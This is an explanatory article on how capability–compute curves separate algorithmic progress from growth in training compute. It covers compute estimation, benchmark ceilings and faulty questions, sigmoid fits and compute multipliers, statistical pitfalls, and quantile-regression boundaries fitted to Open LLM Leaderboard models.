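# Separating algorithmic progress from compute growth with capability–compute curves

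## Capability, training compute and the comparison of model generations

A capability–compute curve is a fitted function that predicts an AI model's performance from the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers use these curves to split the improvement of AI models into the part due to compute growth, as developers use more computation to train each new model, and the part due to algorithmic progress, which is the gain in capability at a fixed amount of computation. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection.

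### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the computers run a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about twice as many, which makes six:

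training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and the formula should include only those.

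Developers often don't disclose the number of parameters or tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's public database of AI models, describes a second method based on hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30–50%. Training the image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak, training used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

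Such estimates can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI grades its figures by whether they are accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90% confidence. Its figure for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports and is in the least precise grade. Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and it warns that analyses relating benchmarks to compute should exclude those models because their estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

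Curve fits put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, mainly because the range of compute is so wide. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable at a given date, has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. On an ordinary axis long enough for today's largest models, every model from 2020 would sit at the left edge. At that growth rate, a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3 misplaces a model by about eight months of frontier growth, and one wrong by a factor of 31 misplaces it by about two years.

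### Benchmark scores and why they level off

The other axis shows capability, usually as a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is the share that the model gets right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, is a common example.

A benchmark score has a maximum, and it usually starts above zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question. Above that floor, the shape of the curve depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose that a model solves every question whose difficulty lies below its capability. If a few questions are very easy, a few are very hard and most are somewhere between, the score rises slowly at first as capability grows, then quickly, then slowly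 again when only the hard questions remain. The result is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve.

Errors in the test can hold the top of the curve below 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the full test is faulty. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, some had no correct option or several, and others were too unclear to answer. A model with perfect knowledge would lose marks on many of these, so it would score between 93.5% and 100%, depending on how often it happened to match a faulty key. A model that had memorised the published answers could score above this level. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence of such memorisation.

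Programming tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent plateau in ability was close to the level at which the faulty tests start to limit scores.

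If a benchmark's floor and error rate are known, a researcher can correct a score by subtracting the floor and dividing by the distance between floor and ceiling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes such a rescaling. The correction is large for the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics in which 43% of the problems in the first three tiers contained errors.

A benchmark is of little use for fitting a capability–compute curve once the best models cluster near the top, because models with very different compute get nearly the same score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable for some other reason, such as a shared weakness that a new training method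 might fix. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language benchmarks with the expected measurement error, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The exact count depends on how they estimate that error. They treat a test of 10,000 questions as though it had only 100, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating but considerably increases the estimated error. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

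### Two curves, one for each generation

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from each. In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60%, and a year later its successor, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scores 75%. Dividing the 15-point gain between compute and methods requires knowing what the older methods would have scored with five times the compute, but nobody trained that model.

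Occasionally, two models from different generations used about the same amount of training compute, so compute cannot explain the difference in their capability. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU. Such pairs are rare, but a fitted curve can estimate the missing comparisons.

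A capability–compute plot has log training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, with one curve for the older generation of models and one for the newer. If methods have improved, the newer curve lies to the left, because its models reach any given score with less compute. Moving along either curve shows how capability rises with compute while methods stay the same. The vertical gap between the curves is the gain in score at fixed compute. The horizontal gap gives the compute multiplier, or how many times as much compute the older generation would need to match the newer one.

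Multiplying a model's training compute by this number gives its effective compute. If the multiplier is 4, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the older generation's terms. On a log scale, the contributions from different sources of growth add up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models the effective compute of leading developers as the product of cheaper hardware (1.4× a year), rising investment (3.57× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year, a figure taken from earlier work). The first two multiply to 5× annual growth in raw compute, and all three to about 14× annual growth in effective compute. On those assumptions, algorithms account for about 39% of the growth in log effective compute.

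This arithmetic needs a single multiplier, which exists only if the curves are parallel. If the newer curve is also steeper, the horizontal gap widens as compute grows, so the multiplier has to be reported with the amount of compute at which it was measured. If the newer curve has a higher ceiling, the older generation would never reach some scores with any amount of compute.

### What counts as a generation, and as progress

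A generation is a group of models that researchers fit together, and they form such groups in different ways.

One way to group models into generations is by release date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, sort openly available models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last ending in March 2025. This gives plenty of models per curve, but they come from both skilled and less skilled developers. A late release may also be a reworked version of a much older model.

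Models can also be grouped by family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The methods are then nearly constant along the curve, but three to five points are few for fitting an S-shape. The strictest grouping is by recipe, meaning the exact architecture, training procedure and data, and it usually requires researchers to train the models themselves.

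"Algorithmic progress" can mean everything that raises capability at fixed training compute, including better data, or only better methods, such as a new network architecture. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter uses "software progress" for the broader sense, because much of the measured gain may come from data. A leftward shift between two curves of released models is always progress in the broader sense, but the curves don't show how much of it came from data and how much from methods.

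The shift also includes the effect of any compute left off the horizontal axis. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest example. The same essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. The usual counts leave out the compute that trained BERT. Including it would eliminate the saving, since the total is slightly more than BERT alone needed. The European Commission likewise lets companies leave out the parent model's compute, although they must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores models reach after post-training (the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant) against the compute of the initial training alone, so using more compute for post-training would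 look like a better method.

### How sigmoid fits became common

Earlier work on scaling laws found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of compute. Benchmark scores have both a floor and a ceiling, which a power law cannot represent together. Finnveden and later Owen tried linear and sigmoidal functions instead. Owen's 2024 study, *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, used publicly available models from different families. Later papers commonly cite it for the finding that scores roughly follow a sigmoid in log compute.

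Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write this relationship in a convenient form. For a score y between 0 and 1, the log-odds are ln(y/(1−y)), and taking log-odds turns a simple sigmoid into a straight line:

log-odds of the score ≈ a + b × log(training compute)

Model families turn compute into capability at different rates, each with its own intercept a and slope b, so pooling them scatters the points around the fitted line. To address this, Ruan and colleagues took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks and extracted the few dimensions along which the models differed most. A single dimension, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, this dimension rose linearly with log compute, and the line accounted for over 90%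 of its variation (R² > 0.9).

Ruan and colleagues then used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks. Predictions from the capability dimensions were much more accurate than predictions from training compute alone, which they attributed to model families differing in efficiency. They could also express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which is effective compute measured relative to Llama 2.

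*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) has since applied the sigmoid to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because sigmoid fits were far more stable than power-law fits. The sigmoid is less reliable at its ends. When all the models are still on the flat lower part of the curve, the data hardly constrain where the steep part will begin, and Ho and colleagues note that Owen found forecasting especially hard at that stage.

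### The evidence and its use in forecasting

Most estimates of how much progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute rely on curves fitted to released models. These models cover the largest range of compute, but developers chose their methods and compute together, and no statistical technique fully separates the two effects. In controlled training runs, researchers compare old and new training methods at the same compute, generally at a scale far below the frontier. In fine-tuning experiments, they give older and newer models the same additional training for a test and measure how much of the gap in scores remains.

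Forecasts depend on the split between algorithmic progress and compute growth because compute may not keep growing at its present rate. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. Leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues in a separate analysis that once this share stops rising, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, half the rate of frontier training compute.

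Suppose that growth in training compute slowed from 5× to 2.5× a year. Growth in log effective compute would fall by 43% if compute were the only source of progress, but by only 26% if algorithms kept contributing the 2.8× a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. The 26% figure assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress does not depend on compute growth. Where a new method's multiplier rises with the scale of training, slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and the drop would exceed 26%.

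## How the gap between two curves becomes a compute multiplier

To turn the gap between two capability curves into a compute multiplier, researchers need an equation for the curves. Zhang and colleagues use this one:

y = floor + L × σ(a + b × z)

The score y lies between 0 and 1, and z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so z = 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the standard sigmoid, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at t = 0. The other symbols are the curve's parameters:

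- L is the height of the curve, so the ceiling is floor + L.
- The slope b is the amount that each tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds.
- The intercept a moves the curve left or right. The curve is halfway between floor and ceiling where a + b × z = 0, so its midpoint is at z = −a/b.

The log-odds are calculated from the corrected score, s = (y − floor)/L. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 30% is 6.7% of the way from the floor to 100%. The corrected score therefore has log-odds of −2.6, whereas the uncorrected score would give −0.8.

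*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses the same curve, but with the sigmoid part written as 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is compute and C_mid is the compute at the midpoint. The slope is b = B ln 10, or about 2.3B.

In an invented example, two generations of models take a test with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. The older generation has its midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP and a slope of 1, so a = −24. The newer generation has the same slope but reaches its midpoint at 10^23.3 FLOP, or about 2 × 10²³, so a = −23.3. A slope of 1 is realistic, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates 0.79 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

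| Training compute (FLOP) | Older generation | Newer generation | Gap in points | Older generation's gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 11.9% | 21.4% | 9.5 | 3.5 points |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | 42.6% | 15.7 | 6.3 points |
| 10²⁴ | 50.0% | 66.8% | 16.8 | 7.5 points |
| 10²⁵ | 73.1% | 84.6% | 11.4 | 5.5 points |
| 10²⁶ | 88.1% | 93.7% | 5.6 | 2.8 points |

### Parallel curves

Suppose that an older model and a newer one get the same score. If their curves share a floor, a ceiling and a slope, the expressions inside the two sigmoids must be equal. With 1 for the older generation and 2 for the newer:

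a₁ + b × z₁ = a₂ + b × z₂

z₁ − z₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/b = Δa/b

A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the compute multiplier is

M = 10^(Δa/b)

In the example, Δa is 0.7 and b is 1, so M is 10^0.7, or about 5. The score does not appear in the formula, so the multiplier is 5 at every level of performance. Mertens and colleagues derive the same expression, and their estimates of 0.692 for the shift and 0.789 for the slope give a multiplier of 7.5.

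The vertical gap is also constant in log-odds, at 0.7, but not in points. The newer generation is 16.8 points ahead at 10²⁴ FLOP and 5.6 points ahead at 10²⁶, even though neither generation's methods change. A narrowing gap near the top of a test is therefore not evidence that algorithmic progress has slowed.

### A steeper newer curve

Now give the newer generation a slope of 1.2 and leave its midpoint at 10^23.3 FLOP. On either curve, the compute needed for a given score is z = midpoint + log-odds/slope. Subtracting one from the other gives

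log₁₀ M = (midpoint₁ − midpoint₂) + log-odds × (1/b₁ − 1/b₂)

With the example's numbers, the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier is 0.7 + log-odds/6. The multiplier is about 3 at a score of 20% (where the log-odds are −1.39), 5 at 50%, and about 12 at 90%.

The two curves cross at a score of about 1.5%, which both generations reach with 10^19.8 FLOP. With less compute than that, the newer methods do worse than the old ones, so a researcher who tried them only in very small training runs would reject them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also point out this danger in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

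Because the multiplier changes with compute, the compute-equivalent gain is defined as a function, f(C), such that a newer model trained with compute C/f(C) matches an older one trained with C. The usual multiplier is the value of this function at one chosen amount of compute, and it depends on whether that amount is used to train the older or the newer model. In the example, the multiplier is 7.4 if the older model is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and 11 if the newer model is.

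A change of slope can also make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything new. In the example, the multiplier is proportional to the newer model's compute raised to the power 0.2. If developers keep the newer recipe and increase compute fivefold each year, the multiplier over the older generation rises by 38% a year. The multiplier over a baseline with the same slope as the newer recipe stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress has little meaning unless the researcher names the baseline.

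The evidence on whether slopes change is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change between release periods. But Gundlach and colleagues found in small training runs that Transformers, the network design behind current language models, gain more from extra compute than the older LSTM design.

### Different ceilings

If the older generation can't score above 80% with any amount of compute, the multiplier grows without limit as the score approaches 80%. With both slopes still at 1 and both midpoints unchanged, the older curve is at 40%, half its ceiling, at 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer generation's advantage is then a factor of 13 at a score of 40%, 63 at 70% and about 5,600 at 79%. At 80% and above, no finite multiplier exists. Near the older ceiling, the multiplier can be almost any large number depending on the score chosen, so the extra points at fixed compute are a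 more useful measure there.

The newer methods can also have the lower ceiling. If the newer generation's ceiling is 80% and the older one's is 100%, the newer generation leads until about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where both score 60%, after which the older one leads. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* illustrates the same kind of crossing and recommends first choosing methods that raise the ceiling, then improving efficiency.

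Faulty questions limit the maximum score equally for both generations of models. If the fitted ceilings differ on the same test, either the models' true ceilings differ, perhaps because some models have memorised the answer key, or at least one fitted ceiling is wrong.

### The return on a doubling of compute

The gain from more compute at fixed methods comes from the slope of the curve at a given point. Differentiating the equation gives dy/dz = L × σ × (1 − σ) × b. Doubling compute adds log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, to z, so

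gain from a doubling ≈ L × σ × (1 − σ) × b × 0.301

The product σ × (1 − σ) is largest at the midpoint, where it is 0.25. For the older generation in the original example, doubling compute from the midpoint adds 7.5 points. From 88%, the formula gives 3.2 points, but the true gain is 2.8 because the curve flattens further during the doubling.

The gain from doubling compute also depends on the height of the curve, L. On a test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, L is 0.7, and doubling compute from the midpoint adds only 5.3 points.

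Algorithmic progress can also be expressed in doublings of compute. A multiplier of 5 equals about 2.3 doublings, so moving from the older methods to the newer ones raises the score as much as doubling compute 2.3 times. If the curves are parallel, this holds at any score, although the number of points gained depends on the model's starting score.

### The test's ceiling and the model's ability

A doubling that adds 7.5 points at one level and 2.8 at another looks like a case of diminishing returns. It may only mean that the test is running out of questions that the model can't already answer. Ho and colleagues separate the two possibilities by using one equation for the test and another for the model. With compute in base-10 logarithms, they are

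score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

ability = q + k × z

Each test has its own difficulty and its own α, which is larger when the questions are similar in difficulty. The model's ability depends on q, the quality of its methods, and on k, the ability that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Substituting the second equation into the first gives back the capability curve, with b = α × k and a = α × (q − difficulty).

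The test's properties cancel in the multiplier, so 10^(Δa/b) becomes 10^(Δq/k). An easy test and a hard one should therefore give the same multiplier if both measure the same ability. But the points gained from doubling compute depend heavily on the test. An older model at 10²⁶ FLOP gains only 2.8 points on the example's test, but 7.5 points on a harder test with the same α where it solves half the problems.

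This suggests a way to detect diminishing returns in ability itself. Suppose that beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds only half as much ability as before. On the harder test, a doubling from the midpoint would then add about 3.8 points instead of 7.5, and the plot of log-odds against log compute would bend. If only the test had a ceiling, the plot would stay straight once the fit accounted for that ceiling. Even when the plot is straight, the return per FLOP falls, because a doubling from 10²⁶ takes a hundred times as much compute as a doubling from 10²⁴.

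Whether the plot looks straight depends partly on the choice of a sigmoid. Mertens and colleagues tried two lopsided versions, one rising more gently near the top and one more steeply, and got very similar results. They had to choose the shapes in advance because their data from 809 models were not enough to estimate all the parameters jointly.

Scores near either end of the scale are also poor measures of ability. One percentage point adds about 0.04 to the log-odds around 50%, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. That equals the gap between the two invented generations, so one extra point near the ceiling could be mistaken for a fivefold gain in efficiency. Near the bottom, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have scored well on them yet.

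### How the slope decides the split

In practice, researchers observe scores and have to infer the slope. Suppose they have one model from each generation. The older one used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 50%, and the newer one used 10^24.7 FLOP, about five times as much, and scored 80%. The log-odds rose by 1.4. Part of this is the effect of compute, b × 0.7, and the remainder is the shift, Δa. Rearranging gives log₁₀ M = 1.4/b − 0.7, so the multiplier depends entirely on the slope:

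| Assumed slope b | Log-odds from compute | Log-odds from better methods | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 126 |

The multiplier is so sensitive to the slope for two reasons. First, halving the slope doubles the exponent in 10^(Δa/b), which squares the multiplier even if the vertical gap at fixed compute is known exactly. A gap of 0.7 would then mean a multiplier of 25 instead of 5. Second, when the newer model also used more compute, a lower slope makes the gap larger, since less of the improvement is due to compute. Together, these effects raise the multiplier from 5 to 126.

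Drawing one line through models from both generations biases the slope upward. In the example, such a line has a slope of 2 and attributes all the improvement to compute and none to better methods. Estimating the slope within a single model family avoids this bias. Ho and colleagues got annual multipliers of roughly 3, 6 and 20 from the same dataset, depending on whether they estimated the slope from all models together, from three families, or from a regression that included release dates.

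An error in a curve's slope has a larger effect on the multiplier the further the curve is extrapolated beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small training runs to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs. They then changed the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction. When they held the altered curve's value fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range of their experiments, they got gains between 485× and 35,860×. When they held the curve's coefficient fixed instead, the gains ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

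The second range is so wide because fixing a coefficient, like fixing the intercept a, fixes the curve's value at z = 0, which is a single FLOP. In the invented example, raising the older generation's slope by 1% while keeping a at −24 lowers its midpoint from 10²⁴ to 10^23.76 FLOP, a factor of 1.7. When slopes are uncertain, it is safer to measure log compute from a point inside the data.

### Release dates and compute rise together

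More models don't necessarily settle the slope. A common approach is to fit a regression with both compute and release date:

log-odds = constant + b × z + g × t

Here t is the release date in years and g is the yearly shift from better methods, so the annual multiplier is 10^(g/b). Suppose that every developer used exactly five times as much compute each year. Then z would rise by 0.7 a year, and the equation would reduce to

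log-odds = constant + (0.7 × b + g) × t

The data would determine the sum 0.7 × b + g, but not b or g separately. If the log-odds rose by 1.4 a year, every row of the table above would fit the data perfectly, even though the annual multipliers range from 1 to 126. Statisticians call this collinearity, and adding a thousand more models on the same trend wouldn't fix it. Variation in compute among models released at the same time would help, and real datasets have some because developers release small models alongside large ones.

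That variation isn't random, though. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens when developers decide how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are. The note responds to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho that related models' loss to their size, their training data and their release date. In simplified form, with only the amount of data D, the true relationship is

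ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

The term ε stands for how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that date. A regression can't include it, because nobody observes it. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression credits the data with the effect of the methods, and its estimate of β is too high. In large samples, the estimate approaches

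β × (1 + covariance of ln D and ε / V)

where V is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. The more closely data and date move together, the smaller V is, so collinearity also magnifies the bias from developers' choices.

The rate of progress is β_year/β, so an estimate of β that is too high makes progress look too slow. The direction of the bias is hard to predict because companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods may be able to lead the field without scaling as far. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulation lets methods vary between developers.

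Estimates of β are about 0.37 from controlled experiments and about 0.04 from the 2024 study. With β_year held fixed, dividing by the smaller number would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The note's equations imply that β_year is too high when β is too low, so the overstatement would be more than ninefold if selection were the whole explanation.

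To avoid the bias, Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods.

### A ceiling that the data can't fix

Far below its midpoint, a sigmoid is almost an exponential curve, with y ≈ floor + L × e^(a + b × z). Doubling L then has the same effect as adding 0.69 to a, so we can't separate the curve's height from its horizontal position using data from this region alone.

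The problem persists even when the data reach the midpoint. Suppose researchers have only older models trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the true curve has a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 1 and a midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP. A curve with a ceiling of 80%, a slope of 1.13 and a midpoint at 10^23.59 FLOP stays within one percentage point of the true curve over that range. On a test with 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points near a score of 50%, so the two curves fit equally well. At 10²⁶ FLOP they are 13 points apart.

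In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this uncertainty in reinforcement learning, measuring compute in GPU-hours. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, then fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 training steps. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable, because any short stretch of a sigmoid is almost straight. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling. The model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted.

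The choice of equation can matter as much as the data. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, performance levelled off near 65%. A power law with a ceiling predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the period from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted to the period from 5,000 to 50,000. A sigmoid predicted 64.5% for both periods. The researchers found it hard to estimate the sigmoid's ceiling, slope and midpoint all at once, so they searched a grid of possible ceilings and midpoints and fitted the slope for each pair.

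Studies of released models treat the ceiling differently. Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor and the height from the data, but don't allow a negative slope or a ceiling above 100%. These limits exclude impossible curves but don't determine whether the ceiling is 80% or 100%. Mertens and colleagues correct scores for guessing and assume a ceiling of 100%, which leaves them fewer parameters to estimate but means their fit can't show whether the ceiling is lower.

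How much this changes the multiplier depends on the score at which researchers measure it. We can compare the newer generation, with its original slope of 1, with each of the two fits to the older generation. At a score of 30%, which the older models have reached, both fits give a multiplier of about 5. At 75%, which they haven't reached, the fit with the higher ceiling still gives 5, while the fit with the lower ceiling gives 39.

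## Fitting the best attainable scores period by period

The most direct way to draw separate curves for successive generations of models is to sort the models by release date and fit a sigmoid to each group. Zhang and colleagues do this for thousands of openly available language models. Each curve they fit is a capability boundary, which only the best few models at each level of compute exceed. On four of six benchmarks, they find that the boundary hardly moved from one period to the next. Taken literally, this means that the best score attainable with a given amount of compute stopped improving, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid algorithmic progress that other studies report.

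### Thousands of models, a few dozen bases

Most of the scores come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran until March 2025. It covers 4,576 models, and the parameter and token counts needed to estimate compute are available for 3,663 of them. Most were made by post-training a base model, or raw text predictor, from a large developer. Zhang and colleagues assign each model only the compute used to train its base model, which ranges from about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

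Some evidence supports predicting post-trained scores from the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models after the same amount of reinforcement learning and finds that those with a lower loss beforehand score higher. The correlation between loss and score is between −0.93 and −0.99, and it strengthens as reinforcement learning continues. Leaderboard models are harder to compare because their developers gave them very different amounts and kinds of post-training.

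The first of the four release periods covers everything up to June 2024, and the other three cover three months each. Many of the models in later periods are new versions of old base models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, is the base for 167 models in the first period and 113, 156 and 197 in the next three. All 633 have the same position on the compute axis, so comparing them across periods shows whether post-training improved. Better methods for the initial training can move the boundary only when a new base model is released.

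The reuse of base models also makes the slope less certain than one would expect from the number of models. Only a few dozen bases have ten or more versions on the leaderboard, and the differences in compute between those bases determine most of the curve's shape.

### A curve that 2% of models exceed

Ordinary curve fitting minimises squared errors, which would pull the curve toward the many mediocre models. Zhang and colleagues use quantile regression instead, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the data falls below. They chose 98%. The method charges a different price for errors in each direction. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the cost, or pinball loss, is

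0.98 × r for a model above the curve

0.02 × |r| for a model below it

If 100 models have the same compute and five of them score above the curve, raising the curve by one point reduces the loss by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 for the models above it and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 for those below, so the fit improves. With only one model above, the same change reduces the loss by 0.98 and adds 1.98, so the fit worsens. The two effects balance when two models in 100 lie above the curve.

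The highest score at each compute level is an unreliable estimate of the best attainable score, because it tends to rise with the number of models even if nobody's methods improve, and a single unusual model can determine it. One version of the small Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the next-best version of the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, and that an isolated spike may come from leaked questions or training aimed at the test.

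The pinball loss has a kink at zero, which makes it awkward to minimise, so they use a smooth approximation:

(1/50) × ln(1 + e^(50r)) − 0.02 × r

The approximation places the curve higher than intended. It counts a model one point below the curve as 0.38 of a model above it, and a model five points below as 0.08, so the curve has to rise until these fractions add up to only 2% of the models. When fitted to the whole leaderboard, the curves lie above about 99.4% of models on average, instead of 98%. Replacing the 50 with 1,000, which removes nearly all the smoothing, changes the attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP by as much as 3.8 points on one of the benchmarks.

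### Testing each boundary on the next period

Zhang and colleagues test whether a boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and comparing it with models from the next, using only levels of compute that occur in both. They divide the compute axis into bins with similar numbers of models and calculate each bin's coverage, the share of models at or below the boundary. Coverage error is coverage minus 98%. If 5% of the later models in a bin beat the old boundary, coverage is 95% and the error is −3 percentage points.

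They compare the sigmoid with three alternatives: a constant, which ignores compute; a separate constant for each bin; and a spline, a flexible, never-decreasing curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and the three pairs of periods. Coverage error here is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.

| Curve | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
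|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Constant in each bin | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

All three curves that use compute beat the constant. The sigmoid fits slightly worse than the spline in the period it was fitted to, and the two tie on pinball loss in the next period. The sigmoid leads in coverage by 0.2 points. That is too little to show that the true boundary is a sigmoid, but it does show that four parameters are enough to describe these data.

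Scoring thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed an algorithm that chooses a smaller sample. It repeatedly adds the model that most reduces the curve's average uncertainty per unit of cost, with a bonus for models at levels of compute where the sample has few. Spending about 20% of the full evaluation cost gives nearly the same curves as scoring every model, and 5% is enough on GPQA and MuSR.

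### Four boundaries held and two moved

The benchmarks test a wide range of skills. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as to include a certain keyword, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions. GPQA has science questions written by experts, and MuSR has long puzzles such as murder mysteries. The attainable scores in the table come from one boundary fitted to all periods together. The medians come from refitting the same curve so that half of the models lie below it. The last column averages the signed errors for the three pairs of periods.

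| Benchmark | Chance score | Median at 10²⁴ FLOP | Attainable at 10²⁴ FLOP | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 29% | 55% | 70% | +1.2 points |
| GPQA | 25% | 31% | 42% | +1.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 56% | +1.2 points |
| MuSR | 34% | 42% | 53% | +1.5 points |
| IFEval | – | 54% | 83% | −1.8 points |
| MATH Level 5 | – | 21% | 54% | −3.1 points |

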